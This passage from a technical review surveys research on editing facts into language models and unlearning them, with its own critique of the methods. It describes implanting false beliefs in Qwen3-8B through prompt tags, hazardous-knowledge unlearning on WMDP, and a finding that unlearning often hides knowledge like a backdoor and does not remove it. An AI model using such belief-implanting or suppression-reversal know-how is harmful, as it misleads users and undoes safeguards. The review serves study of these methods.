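|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
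| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the team taught the first fact made no clear difference. The outcome depended on how much harm the later training did. Part of this may be due to the size of the weight change, because 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and the team did not control for that.

To test whether reducing the overlap between LoRA updates would reduce interference, the team added a penalty that pushed the input directions of each new update to be orthogonal to those of the earlier ones. Accuracy on questions that apply or combine facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, which is no clear gain. There was little overlap to remove, since the average was already only 0.0076 without the penalty, on a scale where 1 means identical, and fell to 0.0029 with it.

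The mathematics of associative memories suggests another reason. An old fact is safe if its key is orthogonal to the directions the new update reads, and making two updates orthogonal to each other doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first update reads the direction $(1, 0)$, the second reads $(0, 1)$, and the old fact has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The updates are orthogonal, but the second acts on the old key with a strength of 0.6. Null-space projection avoids this interference by protecting the old keys.

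The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. The team measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each of these facts, and typically 69% of the increase from the original training remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the old ones as answers without erasing them.

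That does not show that the facts were still available. Repetition had trained the model on almost the same sentence, which could stay probable as a string of words even if the model could no longer use its content. O'Neill and colleagues did not try to recover the answers from the model's internal activity. The damage also extended beyond the invented facts. Even with varied examples, average accuracy on a small set of general questions fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty updates.

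### A belief set in the prompt

Training on documents requires a new run for every new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. They wanted the model to treat whatever the tag contained as something it already knew. To test this, they put a fact the model had never seen into the tag and asked questions about it.

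An answer counted as a success only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the written reasoning. The original model often accepted a tagged fact but usually attributed it to the prompt, so it succeeded only 9% of the time on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Adding documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 training facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 500 raised the rate from 21% to 32%. The model therefore learns mostly a general way of treating tagged statements, which improves as the training covers more facts.

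The results came close to those of models trained on documents about the one fact being tested, both on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. The exception was events after the knowledge cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had found these among the easiest claims to implant, but here the model had no other knowledge of the events and tended to attribute them to the prompt. Beliefs from the tag were also weaker when a user twice insisted that the model was wrong.

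Sutradhar and Roger used the J-lens to look for hidden disbelief, counting how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the newly trained model they were about as rare for a false fact in the tag as for a true one. The new model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts, while models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of it.

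A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the scores, but it trained the model on what the main test measures, so the model may only have learned not to mention its source. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and success was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

### Neighboring facts or varied wording

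Unlike a single repeated sentence, a set of 40,000 documents about oven temperatures expresses the claim in many ways and spells out related facts, such as how hotter ovens affect bakers' hands and budgets. If a model can use a fact only when it also learns related ones, then facts are not separate units of learning. If varied wording is enough, a fact can be taught alone, and repetition fails for some reason other than the lack of related facts.

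Earlier work suggested that varied wording is what helps a model learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found models need to see a fact in varied forms during their original training, and concluded that five rewordings are enough. Slocum and colleagues found that varied wording is not enough for less direct uses of a fact. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Paraphrases worked about as well as more varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on related tasks and estimates. The experiment can't show whether more wordings or more stated consequences of the fact made the difference, because a more varied set of documents is likely to contain both.

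To test the effect of varied wording on its own, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it, with no applications or consequences. They compared this with repeating one statement for the same number of steps. They graded each answer twice. The lenient grade required only that the answer contain the relevant fact, and the strict grade required that it answer the question correctly. The gap between the two scores measures how often the model stated the fact without answering correctly. It was 27.4 percentage points with repetition and 5.4 with varied wording. Repeating the statement for longer did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

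So for consequences one step away, most of the benefit comes from varied wording. The model already knows how cold liquid nitrogen is, and only needs to have learned the fact about Zorvathine in a form it can recall when asked the question. Strict accuracy alone would be stronger evidence, since the gap can also shrink when the lenient score falls. A fact in the prompt doesn't need varied wording. The original model scored 91% under lenient grading when it was given a single statement of the fact along with the question. One sentence is therefore enough for the model to work out the consequences, and the difficulty is in recalling the fact from the weights.

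Training on a fact in several wordings doesn't always let a model combine it with other facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained small models on facts about people in several wordings, which made them reliable on single facts. When the original training text also included two-step statements about some of the people, one model correctly answered 54% of new two-step questions about those people, but only 1% about the others. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found a similar limit in edited models. Models given ordinary finetuning answered two-step questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time when the newly taught fact was the final step, but only about 30% of the time when it was the intermediate step.

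A model finetuned on the news about Home Depot could have the same limit. It might correctly answer who runs the retailer founded by Bernie Marcus and Arthur Blank, because the new fact is the last step in that question. It would be more likely to fail when asked where Home Depot's chief executive went to college, even if it already knew where McPhail had studied. The second paper traces such failures to the model's internal state at the intermediate step. Finetuning leaves that state as far from the new entity as it was before. The paper's method, LEGIBLE, moves the state toward the new entity from layer 8 onward. With LEGIBLE, models answer these questions more accurately than they answered the same chains before the edit.

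## What remains and what is damaged after unlearning

Unlike editing a fact, unlearning removes knowledge without supplying a new answer. A model's owner may want to remove someone's private details, the text of a novel or knowledge that would help build a weapon, while keeping everything else. Ideally, the result would match a model trained without this material. Retraining from scratch would achieve that but usually costs too much, so researchers change the finished model instead.

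### The main methods and their scores

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backward. The researcher collects a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

This loss can rise without limit, so training can continue long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and damage other knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, slows down as it succeeds. If $r$ is the probability of the forgotten text divided by its probability in the original model, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

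$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text has become ten billion times less likely. For a 20-token sentence, that means each token is about three times less likely. Many methods also train on a retain set, which contains knowledge the model should keep, and minimize $-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$.

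Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as randomizing knowledge in dangerous domains while preserving useful knowledge. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the updated model's vector for text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ the original model's. Training minimizes

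$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets. For any text on the forbidden subject, later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector.

The usual scoring also relies on two sets of questions. After unlearning, a model should score badly on questions about the forget set and as well as before on the rest. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used test for the first, has multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards. The second score often comes from MMLU, a general exam covering many subjects. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) object in *RippleBench* that this leaves out everything between the target and general knowledge, where they expect most of the collateral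 damage. The two scores also leave out facts from which someone could infer the forgotten one.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that had to forget that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. They asked the model whether the fact was true, allowed the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and measured its uncertainty by the entropy

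$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is 0 if the model is certain and about 1.58 if all three answers are equally likely. The model counts as knowing a fact if it prefers "Yes" and $H$ is at most 1. Unlearning changed the entropy of the target fact and of two related ones:

| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.411 | 1.205 |
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties | 0.349 | 0.726 |
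| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.132 | 0.361 |

The target's entropy is now above the limit, so it counts as forgotten by the usual test. But the model still assigns a probability of at least 80% to the first of the other two statements and 93% to the second, and together they imply the target. The model may be wrong about these statements, but a false premise can still reveal a true conclusion. The limit is also lenient, because an entropy of 1.205 is compatible with a probability as high as 69% for "Yes".

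To block this inference, the owner would also have to remove one of the two related facts. One of them concerns only Brookfield's own property, and the owner may have no reason to delete it. Any other chain of facts that leads to the target must be broken too. If the target follows from three chains that share no fact, the owner must remove at least three facts besides the target.

Wei and colleagues tested this with 200 facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used five unlearning methods, changed either all the weights or only a LoRA correction, and wrote the forget set either as sentences or as questions. After unlearning, they searched the model's beliefs for chains of up to three links that led to the target. A judge model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the target followed, and the unlearning score was the fraction by which this rating fell. In most settings, the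 score was at least 20% lower when the judge could use the related facts than when it saw only the target. On 50 test cases, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

Some of the inferences are weak, though. In one case, a New Jersey township's location in Somerset County counts as still inferable because the model places a neighboring town there. Neighboring towns can be in different counties, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction.

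Wei and colleagues also found that removing the related facts changed many of the model's answers about nearby facts. When they trained Llama 3 on sentences with NPO and LoRA, 99% of these answers stayed the same, but the unlearning score was only 0.18 for the target alone and 0.01 when the related facts were included. Gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, using questions and updating all the weights, scored 0.90 even with the related facts included. But only 17.5% of the nearby answers stayed the same, partly because the model sometimes stopped following the answer format. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%, so the usual retain test would have missed nearly all of this damage.

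One setting, NPO with LoRA and questions, came close to a good compromise. On Llama 3 it scored 0.59 with the related facts included and left 94% of nearby answers unchanged, but on Qwen2.5 it scored 0.004.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests for a forgotten fact with four kinds of question: direct, paraphrased, reversed, and ones that reach the fact through a chain of two or three facts. Unlearning uses only the direct questions. The facts to keep are about the same subject as the fact to forget. For example, a model that has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should still know where he was born.

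In the first four columns below, a score of 1 means that none of the right answer's wording appeared in the model's answer. In the last column, 1 means that all of it did.

| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Reverse | Several steps | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
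| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent on Mistral removed nearly all the direct answers, but the model did slightly better than before on the reverse questions. This fits the evidence that models store a fact and its reverse separately, since the training targeted only one of them. The score of 0.778 on questions with several steps overstates the effect of unlearning, because the original model already scored 0.582.

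Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS (neighborhood-expanded distribution shaping), adds a term to NPO that trains the model to keep up to ten related facts for each one it forgets. As with editing, better results depend on someone listing the facts related to the target. The nearly perfect scores don't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model that wrote nonsense about Einstein would also score 1. The last column is also hard to interpret, because NPO raised it from 0.728 to 0.938, although unlearning can't have taught Llama 3 new facts about these subjects. The training may have made the model's answers closer in style to the reference answers.

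### Damage that fades with distance

RippleBench measures the knowledge between the target and the general exam. Rinberg and colleagues started from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and had a language model name the topic of each, which gave 584 topics. For every topic they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. After removing duplicates, they had 352,961 questions. The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average fall in accuracy on topics $c$ at that distance:

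$$R(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{c \,:\, d(c) = x}\big[A_{\text{before}}(c) - A_{\text{after}}(c)\big]$$

The articles closest to influenza B are about other flu viruses. Those ranked between about 100 and 250 are still about viruses, and those beyond 500 are unrelated, such as lists of films.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, and all eight did the most damage near the target, with the damage generally fading with distance. Accuracy recovered smoothly under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, but stayed low at every distance under gradient ascent combined with a retain set. Earlier work had reported minimal losses for these methods on MMLU. ELM produced nearly the same curve in four model families, and RMU was similarly consistent in the two where the researchers tried it, so the pattern seems to depend more on the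 method than on the model.

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Rinberg and colleagues cite the argument that a model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so removing the ability completely would require removing those pieces too. This argument doesn't justify other damage. For example, unlearning one researcher may also remove knowledge of another whose name often appears alongside theirs in the training text, even if their work is unrelated.

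The study also found that unlearning affected the original WMDP questions much more than new questions about the same or neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concept in place.

Other factors may explain part of the gap. The new questions come from Wikipedia, so they may test more basic knowledge than WMDP does, which the owner may want the model to keep. They may also be easier to guess. In a sample of the easier ones, people without the relevant facts in front of them chose the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some neighboring articles are also about unrelated subjects. The closest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of that name. Rinberg and colleagues checked that the quality of their questions does not fall with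 distance, but they compared the new questions only with one another, not with WMDP's.

### Too narrow and too broad at once

Unlearning can miss part of its target and still damage knowledge outside it. In an associative memory, both effects depend on how much the keys overlap. Suppose a test question about a dangerous fact has the key $(1, 0)$, a second question about the same fact in another format has the key $(0.1, 0.995)$, and a harmless fact about vaccines has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an unlearning update changes the output for the first key without correcting for correlated keys, 10% of the change carries over to the second question and 60% to the vaccine fact. The model then fails the test question but still answers the second question, and it may get the vaccine fact wrong.

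This update would score very well on both forgetting and retention if the forget set contained only the first question and the retain set contained history and law questions. Incomplete removal also occurs in real models. After unlearning, a model may no longer produce an answer but still pick it out of a list, as one would expect if different formats rely on different neurons. A stronger update would not solve both the incomplete removal and the damage to other facts. To bring the change for the second question up to 60%, the update would have to be six times as strong, and the change to the vaccine fact would then be 3.6 times as large as the one originally intended for the target.

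### Which facts survive

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are harder to remove. They used two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and the US senators of 2000 to 2010. For each they drew a graph that links names appearing together in the novels or in the senators' Wikipedia articles. The entanglement score of a question is

$$\sum_n f(n) \times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

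where $f(n)$ is how often the name $n$ occurs in the question and $h(n)$ is the number of steps in the graph from that name to the nearest central character or senator. A question that names one central character and one person two steps away scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$.

The study compared two unlearning methods in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The first, called WHP after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue texts about the subject generically. The second uses gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on a retain set. Before unlearning, the models recalled the answers to high-scoring questions more often, with correlations averaging 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative for both subjects in all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25.

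Shah and colleagues explain the change of sign by shared parameters. Well-connected facts share many parameters with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent attacks those parameters again and again. The arithmetic supports this. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on fact $i$, one step of ascent on the whole forget set raises the loss on fact $j$ by approximately

$$\eta\, g_j^{\top} \sum_i g_i$$

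Suppose there are 100 facts, each with a gradient of length one. The increase is $\eta$ for a fact whose gradient is at right angles to the others, and $\eta(1 + 9.9)$, almost eleven times as much, for a fact whose gradient has a dot product of 0.1 with each of the other 99. WHP adds new continuations on top of the old ones, and Shah and colleagues think it leaves the old associations mostly intact.

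A test for cause and effect used questions rewritten to raise or lower their entanglement scores without changing their meaning. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, raising low scores cut recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering high scores increased it from 37% to 62%. After WHP, the effects went the other way. These directions match the correlations, but the recall rates before rewriting in the gradient ascent models do not. Recall was higher for high-scoring questions (37%) than for low-scoring ones (13%), although a negative correlation implies the reverse.

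A comparison of four ways of framing the questions raises the same doubt. After gradient ascent, the framing with the highest average score had recall 5 to 17 percentage points higher than the plain question in all eight combinations of model and subject. The change of sign is therefore less certain than its consistency suggests. The score also describes only the wording of a question and the texts about its subject, not anything measured inside the model. Evidence that rewording a question changes recall therefore doesn't show that entanglement in the weights changes it.

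The results may help a model's owner decide what to check after unlearning. A classifier that used the entanglement score, the method, the model's size, the subject and the framing predicted recall on questions it had not seen. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it did not, the classifier ranked them in the right order 83% of the time. After gradient ascent, models were more likely to invent answers to questions with high entanglement scores than to questions with lower scores, whereas the original models showed the opposite pattern.

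### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. In these cases the model had stopped giving the answer but had kept the information. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) say unlearning succeeds when the model is about as uncertain of the answer as a model trained on the same text without the fact. Obfuscation adds misleading alternatives, such as several false birthplaces for one person. This moves some of the probability to the false answers, but the link to the true one remains.

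Sun and colleagues' standard differs from Wei and colleagues', under which a fact is gone only if nobody can infer it from what the model still knows. A model never trained on the statement that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place could still accept the two related statements, which together imply it. That model would pass Sun and colleagues' test but fail Wei and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues' standard may therefore be enough for someone who wants a document removed, but it isn't enough for someone who wants a secret kept.

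Sun and colleagues compared methods on five pairs of little-known people. One method, an improved version of WHP, trained Llama 3.1 8B on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. The model then usually answered open questions wrongly and refused only 9% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with five options, it was still right 37% of the time, compared with 74% before unlearning and 20% by chance. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18% for one pair but rose from 49% to 72% for another. Unlearning also damaged other knowledge. The model now placed Rantzau, the German birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, one of the targets, in the state of New York.

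Yes-or-no questions were less informative because the model answered "Yes" to every question about the targets, whether the statement was true or false. Its perfect score on the true statements therefore doesn't show that it remembered them.

Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Afterward, the model refused 93% of open questions, typically answering that it could find no information about the person, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 19%. Neither result is an independent test, because the method trains on multiple-choice questions and the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused open questions. In a more independent test, which forced the model to choose yes or no, it answered "Yes" to 78% of the true statements and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. The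 difference may come from remaining knowledge or from guesses based on the names, and there were only 23 true statements.

Sun and colleagues argue that the easiest way for a model to learn equal probabilities is to lose the knowledge. But the model could instead keep the facts about Wattenbach and learn a single switch that detects the name and blocks the answer. It would then refuse open questions and spread its choices evenly, just as it would if it knew nothing. Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between hiding knowledge and removing it, and questioning the model doesn't always show which has happened.

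In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap took public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and compared each neuron's weights with those of the same neuron in the original model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning carried over to new questions, they compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular kind of input triggers. Here, the behavior is the failure to answer.

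The way models store facts makes this outcome likely. A single fact usually depends on dozens of neurons or more, so training would have to change many of them to erase it, and most also support related facts that the retain set may protect. A switch that recognizes the subject needs far fewer changes and leaves other answers alone, so it scores well on both the forget set and the retain set. RMU's loss rewards such a switch directly, because it requires only a meaningless vector on forbidden text, not a change to any stored fact. Some newer methods hide knowledge deliberately, by suppressing chosen features of the model's activity only when the forbidden subject comes up.

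Hiding knowledge without removing it may be acceptable when the model's owner runs it on private servers and controls what users can ask. It is a weaker safeguard for hazardous knowledge in a model that anyone can download, because anyone who has the weights can also change the mechanism that hides the knowledge.

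## Training models in which knowledge is more or less entangled

If entanglement causes collateral damage, the same unlearning method should do less harm in a model that stores the target knowledge separately from everything else. Studies of finished models can't test this directly, because training has already fixed how far each model mixes two subjects. Researchers can compare different facts within a model, or different ways of removing the same facts, but either comparison changes something besides entanglement. For example, the well-connected facts that Shah and colleagues studied may also be the ones mentioned most often in the training text. *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that first choose which neurons to change preserve more knowledge than gradient ascent or NPO, and attributes this to leaving irrelevant neurons alone, but those methods also differ from gradient ascent and NPO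 in what they train the model to do.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, point out that unlearning involves a model, a set of data and an algorithm, and that earlier studies of entanglement had varied only the data or the algorithm. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to keep the other two fixed and control how much the model mixes two subjects as it learns them. Ordinary training can mix them thoroughly. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan found in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) that when a model memorizes natural-sounding text, the memorized content becomes entangled with general language ability and is hard to remove afterward.

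### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any passage can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to restrict this. The model makes its predictions as usual, but when the gradient travels backward from the loss through the layers, a mask blocks it at chosen points. The passage then can't change parameters that the gradient reaches only through those points. The experimenter chooses the mask for each passage, or even for each word.

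Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch so that they can later remove its knowledge of a subject. On chosen words in texts about that subject, they slow or reverse learning in the original neurons but let the extra ones learn normally. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage caused by the deletion.

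The researchers first tried routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more knowledge than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when the researchers routed more text. When every forest story was labeled, routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, once the researchers corrected for this general decline.

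In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 biology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and let it relearn from two biology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the removal also affected related words.

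### Why unlabeled text ends up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Training on labeled examples first builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. These features also activate on unlabeled text about the same subject and improve the model's predictions, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text.

This happens because the gradient shrinks as the model's prediction improves. If the model gives probability $p$ to the right next token, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose $p$ would be 0.1 without the reserved neurons and is 0.9 with them. Then $1 - p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and every other parameter that could have learned the answer receives a much weaker signal.

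One experiment routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the other words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the experiment had not routed. An alternative design shows that the part of the model reserved for a topic has to be active on unlabeled text. It gave each layer one MLP for forest stories and another for all other stories, and each story used only one of them. Unlabeled forest stories therefore trained the second MLP, so deleting the forest MLP removed knowledge of forests only when every forest story was labeled.

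### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It blocks changes to the parameters themselves, whereas the original method blocked the gradient at the outputs of neurons and let some information through to other weights. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology: 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. An article's label determines what happens:

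| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of other articles | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them later does little harm. The third row allows absorption, because some articles with other labels also contain biology.

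Shilov and colleagues measured how well absorption works in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run of a 64-million-parameter model, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

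They also checked which parameters unlabeled text would change. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did, as absorption predicts. In the other parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the directions of these gradients may matter more than their sizes.

At any given level of general performance, deleting the reserved parameters left the Wikipedia model with less knowledge of biology than training without the biology articles did. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. To test whether the knowledge was gone, the team retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 after unlearning with RMU and 325 for a model trained without the biology articles. All these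 results are based on the loss on text, and the models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues also used selective gradient masking, but they kept the reserved parameters in place and studied how the separation affected ordinary unlearning methods. They trained six models of the same design, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia data. They applied masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

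To check that this changed entanglement, they took 1,024 texts from each pair of domains and averaged the final layer's vectors over each text. By all three measures of the distance between the resulting groups, biology moved further from other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which left three more entangled models and three less entangled ones. As a control, they compared subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, with the remaining subjects. These two domains, which masking had treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

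They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about how it was trained. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the predictions the model is most confident about and also trains on a retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third method was RMU. For each method, Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings with five random seeds and compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. This rise lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a third, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$.

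| Unlearning method | Damage to retained knowledge in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Damage to subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times | Same direction, small differences |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear pattern |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result, because the six models fall into the same two groups as they do when measured for entanglement. For weight divergence regularization, the models' standard errors overlap. RMU damaged retained knowledge so little in every model that a factor of four is a small absolute difference. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the least entangled ones.

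Because the data and the algorithms stayed the same, the differences must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, since a different training procedure may also change other properties of a model. For example, masking separates biology from other subjects but also concentrates it in a few parameters. Each level of masking also had only one trained model, so the five seeds show how much the unlearning runs vary, but not how much models trained the same way would differ.

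The overlap of gradients predicts the direction of the effect. As with single facts, a small step of gradient ascent on biology raises the loss on other text roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Splitting the parameters into reserved ones ($R$) and the rest ($O$) gives

$$g_{\text{bio}}^{\top} g_{\text{other}} = g_{\text{bio},R}^{\top}\, g_{\text{other},R} + g_{\text{bio},O}^{\top}\, g_{\text{other},O}$$

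Masking makes the first product small, because other text has little effect on the reserved parameters. The second product can remain, because biology still depends on grammar, chemistry and much else outside those parameters. The separated models should therefore show less damage, but still some.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

Other experiments test whether unlearning works better when it changes the parameters that hold the target facts. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing a fact did not show where to edit it, but the tracing might have been wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed that doubt by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented authors. The facts to be forgotten came last in training, and this stage could change only a random 10% of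 the neurons' output vectors. They then ran each of four unlearning methods twice, once on those vectors and once on a different random 10%.

Unlearning worked no better in the region that held the facts than in the wrong region. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, a score for the balance between forgetting and retention averaged 0.619 in the right region and 0.625 in the wrong one. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong region did this about as well as the right one.

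In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about localization. They wrote personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, into known parameters of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in its own random 5% of the individual weights. Existing unlearning methods did not concentrate their changes on the right weights. The best, an improved form of NPO, scored 0.515 on the smaller model's email addresses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues then gave a simple gradient method the true locations. With this method, the model forgot the email addresses, kept the other data and leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, the improved NPO resisted this further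 training equally well. The comparison changes the unlearning objective as well as the location, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the location.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, worked with models that were already trained, so they had to infer where the facts were stored. They changed the sports that 16 or 64 athletes play, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One version of the edit changed the MLP layers that add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete's name, and others changed the parts that causal tracing identified. Only the edits to those MLP layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers after the MLP edits and up to 63% after the edits guided by tracing.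 On a broader set of facts, retraining recovered little after any of the edits, so that test didn't show which edits worked better.

These results are easier to reconcile if where a model is changed affects whether knowledge can return more than it affects the immediate score. As with edits, a change in the wrong place can cancel a stored answer without erasing it. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but did not retrain their models to see whether the facts came back. The place where knowledge is stored also isn't always the best place to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified where the information had gone in a controlled experiment, but that location did not predict which intervention worked better. In its other comparisons, the best choice of parameters depended on the unlearning objective and the type of data.

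None of these tests gave the facts their own parameters. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the chosen vectors were already used for everything else the model knew, and in LACUNA, training on ordinary text continued to change all the weights. Even with a fact's exact location, an unlearning method could therefore damage other knowledge stored there. Selective gradient masking differs because it also trains the model to work without the reserved parameters.

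### Larger models and smaller units

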